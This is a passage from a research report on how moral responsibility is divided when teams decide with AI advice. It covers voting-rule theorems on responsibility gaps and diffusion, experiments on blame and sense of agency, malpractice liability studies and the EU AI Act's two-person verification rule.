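| Yes, yes, yes | Approved | Nobody | Approved | All three |
| Yes, yes, no | Approved | Nobody | Refused | Toronto |
| Yes, no, yes | Approved | Toronto | Refused | Nobody |
| No, yes, yes | Approved | Warsaw and Toronto | Refused | Nobody |
| Yes, no, no | Refused | Warsaw and Toronto | Refused | Nobody |
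| No, yes, no | Refused | Toronto | Refused | Nobody |
| No, no, yes | Refused | Nobody | Refused | Nobody |
| No, no, no | Refused | Nobody | Refused | Nobody |

Under majority rule, a unanimous approval leaves nobody responsible. The Lisbon reviewer could not have guaranteed a refusal, because the other two could have outvoted her. If the Warsaw reviewer had voted no, the Toronto reviewer would have decided the outcome. By the time the Toronto reviewer voted, the grant already had its majority.

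If the Lisbon reviewer votes yes and the Warsaw reviewer votes no, the Toronto reviewer decides the outcome and is solely responsible. If Lisbon votes no and the other two vote yes, Warsaw and Toronto are both responsible, because a no from either would have stopped the grant. Under majority rule, the Lisbon reviewer is never responsible, while the Toronto reviewer is responsible in half of the eight cases. This difference results only from the voting order, which in a distributed team may depend only on time zones.

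Under unanimity, all three members are responsible for an approval because each had a veto. Nobody is usually responsible for a refusal, because no single member could have secured the other votes. Naumov and Tao find the same pattern in the American procedure for launching nuclear missiles, in which the President gives the order and two officers must turn their keys at the same time. All three are responsible for a launch, but none of them is responsible if the country needed to retaliate and no launch took place.

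Secret ballots make the problem worse, because when the three reviewers vote simultaneously under majority rule, nobody is ever responsible. Even in a two-to-one approval, where either yes-voter could have changed the result, neither could have guaranteed a refusal, because that also depended on the others' votes. Yet private votes are the best way to keep members' judgments independent. In the week-long procedure for the foundation's five reviewers, where four matching votes settle an application, at least 56% of applications would end with nobody responsible. The arbiter alone would be responsible for those that reached her.

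The AI's recommendation makes no difference to any of these results. A reviewer who copied the recommendation without opening the file is as responsible as one who studied the file carefully, because only their power over the outcome counts. Giving the AI a vote would change the results. If the first person voted yes, the second voted no and the AI then approved the grant, the AI would be the only participant that could have prevented the approval, but Porter and colleagues hold that an AI cannot be morally responsible. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, suggest that responsibility for what an AI does should for now probably pass to its owners and manufacturers.

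### Elected dictatorships

In this theory, a dictator is someone who can guarantee either outcome from some point in the process. An elected dictatorship is a procedure in which every possible course of events passes through such a point. One person always gains full control of the decision at some stage, but it can be a different person each time, and no election is needed.

Naumov and Tao prove that, when there are two possible outcomes and everyone knows what has happened so far, a procedure has no responsibility gaps if and only if it is an elected dictatorship.

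The first half of the proof is that a dictator is responsible for whatever happened, because she could have forced the opposite. For the other half, suppose that a procedure never leaves a gap, but that one possible course of events contains no dictator. Somebody must be responsible at the end of it, so there is a first point at which a member, Maria, can guarantee one of the outcomes, say approval. She can't also guarantee refusal, or she would be a dictator. Nobody else can guarantee refusal at that point, because two people can't both have the power to force opposite results, and nobody could guarantee either outcome earlier. Events can then continue so that Maria keeps her power to force approval and never gains the power to force refusal. In that case the process ends in approval and nobody could have prevented it at any point, so nobody is responsible, which contradicts the assumption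 that the procedure never leaves a gap.

An elected dictator need not make the decision herself. In one example, a dean can decide a question alone or pass it to a committee of three that votes by secret ballot. Whatever the committee decides, the dean is responsible, because she could have decided otherwise before delegating. The committee members are never responsible. A manager who could decide a case herself but hands it to an AI-assisted team would be in the dean's position.

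In *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making*, Naumov and Tao (2025) consider the opposite problem, in which several people are responsible for one outcome. Their example is the American procedure for passing laws. If the President vetoes a bill that Congress has passed and Congress fails to override the veto, both are responsible for the bill's failure, because the President could have signed it and Congress could have overridden the veto.

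They prove that when people act in turn and know all the earlier moves, only an elected dictatorship can avoid diffusion. With two people, one of them must be a dictator from the start. Roughly, if an early member could have ruled out the eventual outcome, and the last member could also have chosen something else, both are responsible. Avoiding this requires that early members can't rule anything out, so the last member can choose any option. The full proof is much harder and starts by reducing each procedure to its smallest equivalent.

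An elected dictatorship can still diffuse responsibility. For example, Congress, treated as a single agent, is a dictator from the outset because it can either reject a bill or pass it and override any veto. A majority vote by secret ballot avoids diffusion without a dictator, but only because no one is ever responsible.

### Where the theorems stop applying

The theorem about gaps depends on there being two options. Suppose the foundation can fund the clinic, refuse it or offer a one-year trial. The Lisbon reviewer crosses out one option, and the Warsaw reviewer chooses between the other two. Lisbon could have crossed out whichever option Warsaw chose, so somebody is always responsible, although neither of them can guarantee all three outcomes. (Both are responsible, so the procedure still has diffusion.)

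Naumov and Tao add that a responsible person must have known how to prevent the outcome. If Alice holds out two straws and Bob draws the short one, he could have drawn the long one, but he had no way of knowing which it was. With this condition, gap-free procedures and elected dictatorships no longer match exactly. Every gap-free procedure still gives somebody the power to bring about either outcome, but that person may know how to bring about only one of them.

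Hiding the earlier votes therefore removes the Toronto reviewer's responsibility even when the others have split, because she doesn't know that her no would stop the grant. But the model covers only a reviewer's knowledge of the voting, not of the clinic. Suppose the Lisbon reviewer knew that the applicant had already bankrupted a similar clinic and kept quiet about it. Under majority rule, she is still not responsible for the approval, because she could probably have persuaded the others to refuse but couldn't have guaranteed it.

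The definition seems too strict in medicine as well. In breast screening, either radiologist can send a scan to the consensus meeting, but neither can guarantee a recall, because the people at the meeting have to agree. If both radiologists carelessly miss an obvious tumour, neither is responsible under the definition for the woman not being recalled. Most people would probably still blame the radiologists and conclude that the definition is flawed.

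Changing the order of decisions can sometimes close a responsibility gap. Jiang and Naumov imagine a dance team that must send a woman and a man in the same colour to an opening ceremony. Ann, Bob and Charles each choose between red, white and blue. If they choose without consulting one another and Ann matches neither man, nobody is responsible. If Ann chooses first, either man could have matched her, so both are responsible. If she chooses last, only she is responsible. But choosing last also makes her an elected dictator, because she can always decide whether to match one of the men or neither of them.

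Jiang and Naumov count responsibility only for bad outcomes, which makes gaps easier to avoid. A foundation that worried only about bad grants could require a unanimous secret ballot. Every member would then be responsible for each approval, so responsibility would be diffused, but nobody would be a dictator. The foundation would still have gaps when it refused good applications. With three or five voters, anyone can check a rule by listing the possible votes. Jiang and Naumov prove that, under standard assumptions about computation, no efficient general method exists for checking complicated rules with many participants.

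### Contributing to a decision nobody could stop

In many American states, a prisoner on death row can receive clemency only if a board and the governor both support it. Suppose both refuse and the prisoner later turns out to have been innocent. Neither could have guaranteed clemency alone, but, as Jiang and Naumov point out, each refusal was enough to ensure the execution. Philosophers call this "seeing to it" that something happens. By this standard, a reviewer with a veto who refuses a good clinic is responsible for the refusal. The standard also leaves no gap in responsibility when three reviewers vote in turn under majority rule, because whoever casts the second yes makes approval certain. It doesn't help with secret majority ballots, where no single vote makes the result certain.

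*Voids or Fragmentation* (Braham and van Hees, 2018) uses a broader definition with three conditions. The person must be able to plan and tell right from wrong, must have contributed causally to the outcome, and must have had a reasonable way to avoid or reduce the risk of contributing. An action contributes if it is a necessary element of some set of conditions that was sufficient for the outcome.

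When all three reviewers vote yes, any two of their votes are enough for approval. Each vote contributes because it belongs to a pair that would not be enough without it. Each reviewer could also have voted no, so all three can be responsible for the approval even though none of them could have prevented it alone. In a two-to-one approval, the two who voted yes can be responsible, but the dissenter is not.

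In *Responsibility and blame* (2004), Chockler and Halpern treat responsibility as a matter of degree. They count how many other votes would have to change for one person's vote to become decisive. If that number is k, the person's degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1).

| Lisbon, Warsaw, Toronto | Could have prevented approval | Made approval certain | Contributed and could have avoided it | Degree for each yes-voter |
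|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes, yes | Nobody | Warsaw | All three | 1/2 |
| Yes, yes, no | Nobody | Warsaw | Lisbon and Warsaw | 1 |
| Yes, no, yes | Toronto | Toronto | Lisbon and Toronto | 1 |
| No, yes, yes | Warsaw and Toronto | Toronto | Warsaw and Toronto | 1 |

The contribution column comes closest to how most people would describe a vote, and it doesn't depend on who votes first. Under the graded version, oddly, people become less responsible the more they agree. Each voter's degree is 1/6 in an 11–0 vote and 1/501 in a 1001–0 vote. Since members who copy the same AI agree more often, showing everyone the AI's score could reduce each member's degree of responsibility, even though copying is hardly an excuse.

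The requirement of a reasonable alternative allows genuine excuses. Braham and van Hees give the example of a bank teller who could have stopped a robbery only by risking her life. A junior social worker who is afraid to contradict her supervisor about a risk score has a much weaker version of the same excuse.

Their definition can also leave nobody responsible, which they call a void. One cause is a justified but false belief that leads everyone to rule out a possibility entirely. Braham and van Hees think this is too unusual to worry about in committees. A shared AI might make it more common, because a reliable system that made a rare mistake could give every member the same justified false belief. Even then, the members would have to be certain, because a reviewer who thought there was any chance of the clinic failing had the safer option of voting no.

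Braham and van Hees also have a theorem about dictators. They call responsibility fragmented when people are responsible for different features of an outcome. In their example, a hiring committee splits evenly between Alice, Ben and Charlie, and the chair breaks the tie in favour of Ben. Alice and Ben specialise in social choice theory, and Charlie in econometrics. The member who voted for Alice is responsible for the department hiring another social choice theorist, but not for its hiring a man. The member who voted for Charlie is responsible for its hiring a man, but not for its hiring another social choice theorist. Only the chair is responsible for every feature of the appointment.

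According to the theorem, if there are at least three possible outcomes, a procedure that never leaves responsibility voids and never fragments responsibility must have a dictator. Braham and van Hees would rather accept fragmentation than voids or dictators. They admit that fragmentation makes responsibility harder to trace, and that people with equal votes may end up unequally responsible. But on a panel whose members have different jobs, such as a tumour board, fragmentation may be what the organisation wants.

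### Could the group itself be responsible?

Suppose the foundation funds a clinic only if the area needs it, the applicant can run it and the budget is sound. The reviewers vote on each question separately, and software combines the majority answers into a decision.

| | Needed? | Able applicant? | Sound budget? | Own conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lisbon | Yes | Yes | No | Refuse |
| Warsaw | Yes | No | Yes | Refuse |
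| Toronto | No | Yes | Yes | Refuse |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | The foundation funds the clinic |

A foundation's decision procedure can approve a grant that all three of its reviewers oppose. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Philip Pettit, later joined by Christian List, has argued that such a procedure can leave no individual member responsible (Duijf and Van De Putte, 2022, *The problem of no hands*). Pettit's answer is that the group as an agent can be responsible even when none of its members is. Braham and van Hees (2009) discuss this answer alongside Thompson's problem of many hands in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*.

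Braham and van Hees reply that the members had an alternative. The Toronto reviewer could have said that the budget was unsound, which would have blocked the grant. They consider this kind of strategic voting reasonable, so they see no void. Pettit does not consider it reasonable, and for expert panels he seems to have the better argument. An organisation that asks a reviewer about a budget wants to know what she thinks of it, and false answers would spoil the independent judgments that make pooling useful. As a simple precaution, the organisation could also ask members to vote on the grant itself, and hold a discussion if the two results conflict.

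Holding a group responsible can be attractive even when individuals are responsible too. *Responsibility Gaps* (Da Silva, 2024) describes cases such as the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, where, on leading theories, the individuals' combined responsibility seems too small for the harm. An organisation can also apologise, pay compensation and change its procedures, which no single reviewer can do for it.

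The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* covers two questions that remain controversial: whether it makes sense to hold a group morally responsible, and whether doing so is productive or fair to the people who end up being blamed. Blaming the foundation could be unfair to a reviewer who voted no and too easy on one who hid what she knew. Group responsibility is therefore most convincing as an addition to individual responsibility, for cases where the procedure itself was at fault, such as the one in the table. Even then, whoever chose the procedure may be individually responsible for that choice.

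### The Accountability Horizon

In most of these examples, the AI gives its advice and then takes no further part. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, study systems in which people and AI agents keep responding to one another. They argue that once the AI agents are independent enough, no one can divide responsibility among the participants in an acceptable way. (They call this accountability, but their subject is what this report calls responsibility.)

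In their model, people and AI agents form a network, with an arrow wherever one participant's output influences another. The theorem concerns mixed loops, which contain at least one person and one AI. In the hospital example, a diagnostic AI informs a treatment AI, which advises a physician. The physician's updates then go back to the diagnostic AI.

Tibebu and Shemtaga give each AI two autonomy scores between 0 and 1. Executive autonomy is the share of the AI's actions that its human supervisor would not approve. Epistemic autonomy measures how little the supervisor's beliefs reveal about the AI's. They multiply the two scores for each AI and use the lowest product among the AIs in mixed loops, which they call Λ.

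They then propose four requirements for dividing responsibility.

| Requirement | What it means |
|---|---|
| Attributability | Only participants who affected an outcome can be responsible for it. |
| Foreseeability | Nobody's share can be larger than the probability with which they could foresee the outcome. |
| Non-vacuity | At least one participant has more than a trivial share. |
| Completeness | The shares add up to 100%. |

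If the smallest mixed loop has n members, the threshold is

Λ* = 1 − 1/n.

According to the theorem, no division of responsibility can meet all four requirements when Λ exceeds the threshold. Tibebu and Shemtaga consider an outcome that only the members of the loop can affect, so only they can be responsible for it. The more autonomous the AIs are, the less anyone in the loop can predict, and Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − Λ. This limits each member's share of responsibility to 1 − Λ, so the shares of all n members add up to at most n(1 − Λ). Above the threshold, this total is less than 100%, so some responsibility belongs to nobody.

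For a loop of three, the threshold is about 0.67. The hospital's AIs have products of 0.255 and 0.175, so Λ is 0.175, well below the threshold. In a financial trading example, Λ is 0.621, just under the threshold. If Λ rose to 0.70, the three members' shares of responsibility could total at most 90%, leaving 10% unassigned. Audits and oversight boards would not help, because they don't change what anyone could have foreseen. Making the AI more transparent could help, but only by reducing its epistemic autonomy.

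The theorem doesn't apply to most of the teams described in this report. When people decide after an AI scores a file, reads a mammogram or ranks a child's risk, there is no loop, and Tibebu and Shemtaga say the problem can't arise. An AI that argues with reviewers or revises a draft in response to their comments does create a loop. But the theorem also requires that nobody outside the loop can affect the outcome. Its proof assumes that outsiders don't influence what the loop's members do, which is unrealistic for a reviewer who also listens to her colleagues.

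A more basic problem with the proof is that its foreseeability and completeness requirements conflict whenever an outcome is sufficiently uncertain. Suppose a reviewer reads an AI's score and decides alone, and both she and the AI can foresee only a 30% chance that the clinic will close. If it does close, the foreseeability requirement limits each of their shares to 30%, so at least 40% of the responsibility is unassigned. This conflict requires neither a loop nor an autonomous AI. Tibebu and Shemtaga avoid it below the threshold only by assuming that the participants' probabilities always add up to at least 100%.

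The limit of 1 − Λ also fails for common outcomes. If a loop rejects 95% of all applications, its members can foresee a rejection with about 95% confidence, however independent the AI is. With Λ at 0.9, the proof would cap that confidence at 10%. A formula in the paper's appendix accounts for how common the outcome is, but the limit used in the proof does not.

Tibebu and Shemtaga tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated networks and found no exceptions. As they acknowledge, this shows only that their calculations are consistent with the model. They have not measured the autonomy of any AI in a real organisation.

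The threshold is therefore not a sound basis for deciding how much autonomy to give an AI. But the paper does identify a real tension. An AI whose beliefs are independent of its supervisor's has high epistemic autonomy, and that independence also makes its opinion worth adding to a team's. If a team values an AI because it notices things people miss, the team can't also expect to foresee everything the AI will do.

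The conflict between the requirements is also a reason to drop one of them. People are often responsible for harm they thought unlikely, such as a crash caused by speeding, so a 30% chance of foreseeing an outcome need not limit anyone to a 30% share of the responsibility. Tibebu and Shemtaga prefer to assign responsibility to groups of participants instead of individuals. They add that the impossibility disappears in traditions such as Ubuntu and Confucian ethics if responsibility there requires only that the group as a whole helped cause the outcome.

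### Is shared responsibility a fault?

Naumov and Tao treat diffusion of responsibility as generally undesirable, because each person can point to someone else. In a collision between two self-driving cars, for example, the owners and developers of each car may blame those of the other. Jiang and Naumov reject the idea that making more people responsible increases accountability. They mention the bystander effect, in which people who see something going wrong leave it to others to intervene.

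A year later, Mohsen and Naumov (2026) made the opposite case in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*. They propose designing procedures so that at least k participants are responsible for every harmful outcome, a property they call peer k-oversight. If two participants could each have prevented a harm, one faulty or malicious participant can't cause it alone.

In their example, six factories discharge waste in turn, each into one of two neighbouring lakes. There are three lakes, each next to four factories, and the fish in a lake die only if it receives waste from all four. If one AI agent controls every factory, it alone is responsible for any deaths. If one agent controls the first three factories and another controls the last three, either agent can keep the fish alive by sending one load to each lake, because the other can then add at most two more loads to any lake. Both agents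 are therefore responsible if the fish die.

Mohsen and Naumov prove that if any division of control achieves k-oversight, then k participants are enough to achieve it. The proof gives each point in the process a safety level, which is zero when harm has occurred. Each step can lower the level by at most one, and every decision includes an option that doesn't lower it. If the process starts at level k or higher, each of the k participants can take charge of the decisions at one level. Harm can occur only if the process falls through all of these levels, and at each one the participant in charge could have chosen the safe option. An efficient method can determine whether such a division exists and construct it if it does.

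The two papers therefore describe the same arrangement, one as diffusion and the other as oversight. Under the unanimity rule, all three reviewers are responsible for a bad grant, and any of them could have stopped it. Sharing responsibility this way is useful before the decision, when the foundation wants someone to catch a mistake, but it becomes a problem afterwards if the reviewers can use one another as an excuse.

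How much protection vetoes give depends on whether people use them and whether they make the same mistakes. Skitka's pairs of students missed as many events as students working alone, although both members of a pair could see the instruments. Among the foundation's five reviewers, who each had a veto, copying the AI's score raised the rate of false approvals from 0.2% to 3.9%. Each reviewer had the formal power to block a false approval, with or without copying.

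Shared responsibility is therefore easier to defend when the people who share it check different things. The foundation could give each of two reviewers a veto. One would read the application without seeing the AI's score, and the other would check the score against the file. Both would be responsible for a bad grant, and each would answer for a specific task. How guilty they would feel and whom the applicant would blame are psychological questions.

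## Whom do people hold responsible, and how responsible do members feel?

If the foundation wrongly rejects the clinic, the applicant may blame the reviewers less because an AI advised them, or more because they should have known better. The reviewers may also feel more or less responsible, and not necessarily in line with how much the applicant blames them. Psychologists have studied both reactions, though mostly in cases where one person works with one AI.

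### Two partners at a bank

*AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four online experiments with 1,801 people. Participants read about two partners who processed loan applications together and whom an investigation had found responsible for an error. One partner was always human. The other was an AI system in half of the versions and a human in the rest. The story didn't indicate which partner had made the mistake. Participants then divided responsibility between the two on a scale from 0 to 100. Some imagined being the human partner, while others judged a stranger.

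| The pair's error | Who the human partner was | Human's share with an AI partner | Human's share with a human partner | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination (first experiment) | The participant | 47.8 | 40.8 | 7 |
| Falsified finances | A stranger | 64.6 | 51.4 | 13 |
| Wrong file numbers | A stranger | 65.0 | 53.8 | 11 |
| Loans too large to repay | The participant | 58.9 | 48.5 | 10 |
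| Discrimination (fourth experiment) | A stranger | 64.1 | 55.1 | 9 |
| Discrimination (fourth experiment) | The participant | 55.6 | 45.3 | 10 |

(The paper's overview lists 65.6 and a difference of 14 for the falsified finances, but its statistical tests fit the figures above.)

The human's share of responsibility was about 10 points higher with an AI partner, and every difference was statistically significant. The seriousness of the error made no significant difference. When both partners were human, most people who judged a stranger divided responsibility fairly evenly, but answers varied about twice as much when one partner was an AI.

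Nyilasy and colleagues think people see an AI as less autonomous because it works within limits that others have set, so they see the human as the one who could have questioned or overridden the result. In the second experiment, participants rated the human as more autonomous when the partner was an AI, and these ratings statistically accounted for 5.3 of the 12.2 points by which the human's share of responsibility rose. Two other explanations had less support. Having an AI partner didn't significantly threaten people's sense of their own worth. Participants thought the AI had less of a mind than a human colleague, but this didn't predict how they divided responsibility.

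The autonomy explanation is plausible but not well tested. Participants rated autonomy after they had divided the responsibility, so they may have chosen ratings that justified their earlier answer. A better test would describe the same AI as free to decide in one version and tightly restricted in another.

Nyilasy and colleagues regard an even split as the reasonable answer, since the story gave no grounds for blaming either partner. Porter and colleagues would disagree, because they hold that an AI can't be morally responsible for anything. By that standard, the participants blamed the AI too much rather than too little. The scale also left out the bank and the software's developers, so participants who blamed the developers could show it only by moving the slider towards the AI.

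Earlier research seems to contradict these results. *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2022) summarises experiments on biased decisions in courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare. Participants held the human decision-maker less responsible when an AI had contributed to the decision, even though they expected algorithms to be less accurate in these areas. The AI's input reduced the responsibility they assigned to the human to about the same level as a human adviser's input did.

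Much of the conflict arises because the studies made different comparisons. The MIT researchers tested the effect of giving a decision-maker help from an AI, while Nyilasy and colleagues tested the effect of replacing a colleague with an AI. Nyilasy and colleagues did not test a loan officer working alone. Any partner may therefore reduce a person's share of the blame, but an AI may reduce it less than a colleague would.

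The two sets of results still differ on whether an AI is blamed as much as a person, perhaps because the MIT experiments concerned advisers, while the partners in the bank's research worked side by side. People may also consider who acts last, which in an AI-assisted decision is always a person. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) swapped the roles of a human and an AI, and its results fit earlier findings that people see whoever carries out an action as more of its cause.

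The foundation's AI is an adviser, so the MIT experiments are probably the closer match. But organisations don't always describe their software as an adviser. Fortune (2026) reports a Boston Consulting Group survey in which nearly a third of managers in the United States, Canada and the European Union framed AI as a teammate or an employee.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes people who take the blame when an automated system fails, although they had little control over it. The title compares them to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but the blame they absorb protects the technology's reputation.

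Her main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so the operators inferred it from another tank, which was still full. Thinking there was too much water, they turned off the emergency pumps. Newspapers blamed human error. But the plant's managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the trouble, and had told workers to test valves in a way that cut corners. Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that the public focused on them and overlooked the managers, designers and regulators.

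Elish sees a similar pattern in the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, whose pilots flew using highly automated controls, and in the treatment of the safety driver in an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. She chose these cases to explain an idea, so they can't show how often the pattern occurs. The lending experiments don't prove that the human partner was a moral crumple zone either. For that, the loan officer would need to have had little control, and the story didn't say how much she had.

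The idea is also harder to apply when several people work with the machine. At Three Mile Island, the blame fell on the operators as a crew. In the Colorado child protection teams, it might fall on the whole team, on the supervisor who read out the score and approved the decision, or on the worker whose notes recorded it. A family might blame whoever is named on the letter.

### Overruling an AI that was right

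People are particularly hard on a professional who dismisses a correct warning. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors in two imaginary lawsuits against a radiologist. In one, the radiologist had missed bleeding in a patient's brain. About 56% sided with the patient when the story didn't mention AI, 50% when an AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

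Jurors were more lenient when told how often the AI's all-clear was wrong. When both the radiologist and the AI had missed the bleed, this information reduced the share who sided with the patient from a half to a third.

The order of events also affects blame. Penn State Health News (2026) describes a follow-up in which an AI flagged a brain scan and the radiologist wrongly dismissed the flag. It reports that nearly 75% of jurors thought the radiologist had failed in her duty of care if she looked at the scan only once, after the AI had flagged it. This fell to 53% if she had also read the scan beforehand without the AI, even though she had then missed the bleed twice. Recording a judgment before seeing the advice may therefore protect reviewers from blame as well as keep their opinions independent. But an organisation could also adopt the step only because it looks careful.

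Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, asked 2,808 people to rate from 1 to 7 how reasonable a doctor's decision was. The doctor chose between a standard and an unusual dose of chemotherapy for a cancer patient, who came to harm in every version. When the AI recommended the standard dose, American laypeople rated doctors who accepted the advice 5.45 and doctors who rejected it 4.74. German physicians rated them 6.03 and 5.31. When the AI recommended the unusual dose, doctors received similar ratings whether they accepted or rejected the advice.

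A doctor who rejects standard advice from the AI departs from both usual practice and the AI's recommendation, so the first comparison mixes two possible faults. Comparing only doctors who gave the unusual dose is more revealing. Americans rated these doctors 5.16 if the AI had recommended the dose and 4.74 if it had not, which suggests that the AI's support offered some protection. German laypeople's ratings did not differ significantly (4.80 and 4.73).

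If professionals expect more blame for overruling an AI than for following it, they have a reason to follow advice they think is wrong. Hindsight strengthens that reason. When the screening readers studied by Warren and colleagues overruled the AI, they were right far more often than wrong. But a jury would hear the case of a woman whose cancer they had dismissed, and probably never hear about the many women they had spared unnecessary tests. None of these mock trials involved a panel, so they can't show whether jurors would blame two readers who agreed to dismiss a flag less than one who dismissed it alone.

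### Feeling less in control

How responsible people feel depends partly on their sense of agency, the feeling that they caused something to happen. In *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency*, Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026) measured this feeling in two online experiments, analyzing data from 123 and 102 people. Participants watched a circle grow and pressed a key to stop it. They lost fewer points the longer they waited, but lost the most if the circle turned red first. They played some rounds alone and others with an artificial partner called Bobby, a smiling face on the screen that could also stop the circle. The second experiment added rounds in which Bobby only watched.

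After each round, participants rated how much control they felt over the outcome. They also held down a key to estimate the time between a tone, which sounded when the circle stopped, and the circle's change of colour. People tend to perceive the gap between their own action and its effect as shorter than it is, which psychologists call temporal binding. Le and colleagues used it as an implicit measure of agency, taking a shorter perceived gap to indicate a stronger sense of having caused the effect.

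| | Alone | Bobby watched | Bobby could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt control (1 to 100), first experiment | 68.7 | – | 63.5 |
| Felt control, second experiment | 71.6 | 69.7 | 62.0 |
| Perceived gap as a share of the real one, first experiment | 98% | – | 91% |
| Perceived gap, second experiment | 89% | 87% | 84% |

Participants felt less in control when Bobby could act, even in rounds where they stopped the circle themselves. The implicit measure showed the opposite effect. Le and colleagues suggest that people consciously share responsibility with a partner, while a more automatic process tracks their own actions more closely to tell them apart from the partner's.

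The result for felt control is more convincing. It appeared in both experiments and disappeared when Bobby could only watch. Participants may also have judged their control accurately, because Bobby might have stopped the circle if they hadn't. The perceived gap, by contrast, didn't differ significantly between the rounds in which Bobby watched and those in which he could act. Researchers also dispute whether temporal binding measures agency at all, since some have found it for involuntary movements. The perceived gap therefore doesn't establish that people unconsciously feel more responsible beside an AI.

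Dolan (2026), in *The bystander effect applies to virtual agents, new psychology research shows*, points out that Le and colleagues had no human partner for comparison. An earlier thesis, *The sense of agency when working with human and robotic partners*, compared human and machine partners. In its first three experiments, people reported less control with a partner than without one, whether they believed the partner was a human, a robotic avatar or a preprogrammed computer. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019), in *Sharing responsibility with a machine*, likewise found no difference in how responsible people felt for a decision about dividing money when they made it with another person or with a machine.

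This conflicts with the lending experiments, in which people accepted more responsibility beside an AI than beside a colleague. Kirchkamp and Strobel's participants made a choice themselves, whereas those in the lending experiments imagined being bank employees and judged an error they had read about. People may accept responsibility more readily in a story than for a decision they have made. Control and responsibility also differ, since an employee could feel that she had little control over an AI-assisted decision and still believe she was to blame.

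Groups of people without any AI have a similar effect on their members. In *Joining a group diverts regret and responsibility away from the individual*, El Zein and Bahrami (2020) let 125 people, and then another 496, choose between lotteries alone or by voting in a group. People who had decided alone switched to a group more often the worse their last result was. *Shared responsibility decreases the sense of agency in the human brain* gives a political example. When nobody found weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, the intelligence agencies defended their reports by saying that everyone had agreed at the time.

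### Telling doctors who is responsible

An organisation can tell people who is responsible, even if it can't easily control how responsible they feel. Liu and Wu (2026), in *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, tested whether telling them changes the quality of decisions. They randomly assigned 105 Chinese physicians to four groups and analysed 96, after excluding nine who failed attention checks. Each physician diagnosed ten written cases adapted from a medical licensing exam, saw advice from ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) and could then revise the diagnosis.

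| Message to the physicians | Correct final diagnoses | Gap between confidence and accuracy (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| None about responsibility | 59.2% | 0.15 |
| The physician is fully responsible | 59.6% | 0.19 |
| Responsibility is shared equally | 49.6% | 0.38 |
| A prompt to verify and take responsibility, shown when physician and AI disagreed | 71.7% | 0.04 |

The prompt raised accuracy by 12.5 percentage points compared with no message (p = 0.004). Equal responsibility appeared to lower accuracy, though not significantly (p = 0.07), and it clearly made physicians' confidence a worse guide to whether they were right. Full responsibility had no detectable effect on accuracy, but with only 24 physicians in each group, the true effect could range from a nine-point loss to a ten-point gain.

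Liu and Wu attribute the prompt's success to its timing, since it reminded physicians of their responsibility just when they had a conflict to resolve. But according to the trial's protocol, also titled *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*, this group saw how confident the AI was, so the prompt may not have been the only difference. Physicians could have used that information to decide when to trust the AI, whatever they believed about responsibility.

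Some of the results are also hard to explain. Physicians in the equal-responsibility and prompt groups started with similar accuracy and revised their diagnoses about equally often, yet finished 22 points apart. After exclusions, all four groups had exactly 24 physicians. The simple randomisation that Liu and Wu describe would produce this only about once in 900 trials, though the platform may have filled quotas instead. According to the journal article, the trial was preregistered before data collection, but the protocol specifies only that this happened before the formal analysis. The trial is a weak basis for hospital policy, but it does justify testing such prompts again, preferably without the AI's confidence score.

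Liu and Wu also didn't measure how responsible the physicians felt. They suggest that sharing responsibility with the AI made physicians less careful, but acknowledge that they can't confirm this.

### Several people and one AI

The closest test with groups is still the reoffending experiment by Chiang and colleagues, which found no significant difference between groups and individuals in how they divided blame. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that future work study larger teams, and Le told Dolan she would like to know what happens with three or more participants.

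The 10-point shift in the lending experiments could be much smaller in a team. Observers there gave the AI about 35 points out of 100, or 71% of an equal share. If they treated an AI working with five reviewers the same way, the AI would get about 12 points instead of an equal share of 16.7. Each reviewer would get 17.6, less than one point more than if the sixth participant were human. But observers might not spread the extra blame evenly. If they blame whoever seems most autonomous, as Nyilasy and colleagues believe, most of it could go to a chair or supervisor who had the power to overrule the others.

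The drop in felt control is the finding most likely to extend to teams in some form, because it also occurs when the partner is human. But adding an AI to a team may not lower felt control much further. A reviewer with one vote in five already has little control over the result, and sharing the decision with four colleagues may have reduced her sense of responsibility before she sees the AI's score. To measure the AI's own effect, researchers would have to compare the same kind of team with and without it.

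The prompt that Liu and Wu tested would also need a new design for teams. It appears when one physician disagrees with the AI, but members of a team can disagree with each other. If three of five reviewers want to fund the clinic and the AI recommends rejection, the software could prompt those three, all five or only the chair. If it prompted only the three, the two who agreed with the AI would not be asked to take extra care, although they may have checked its advice less.

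## What does the law require of teams, and what should they record?

Organisations can usually choose how many people check an AI's advice, but European law will soon set a minimum for remote biometric identification, in which software identifies a stranger by comparing, say, a face on camera with a database of faces. Under Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act, as given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a deployer may not act on such a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover software that only checks whether people are who they say they are, such as a phone's face unlock, because the definition on artificialintelligenceact.eu excludes it.

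### Two people for every match

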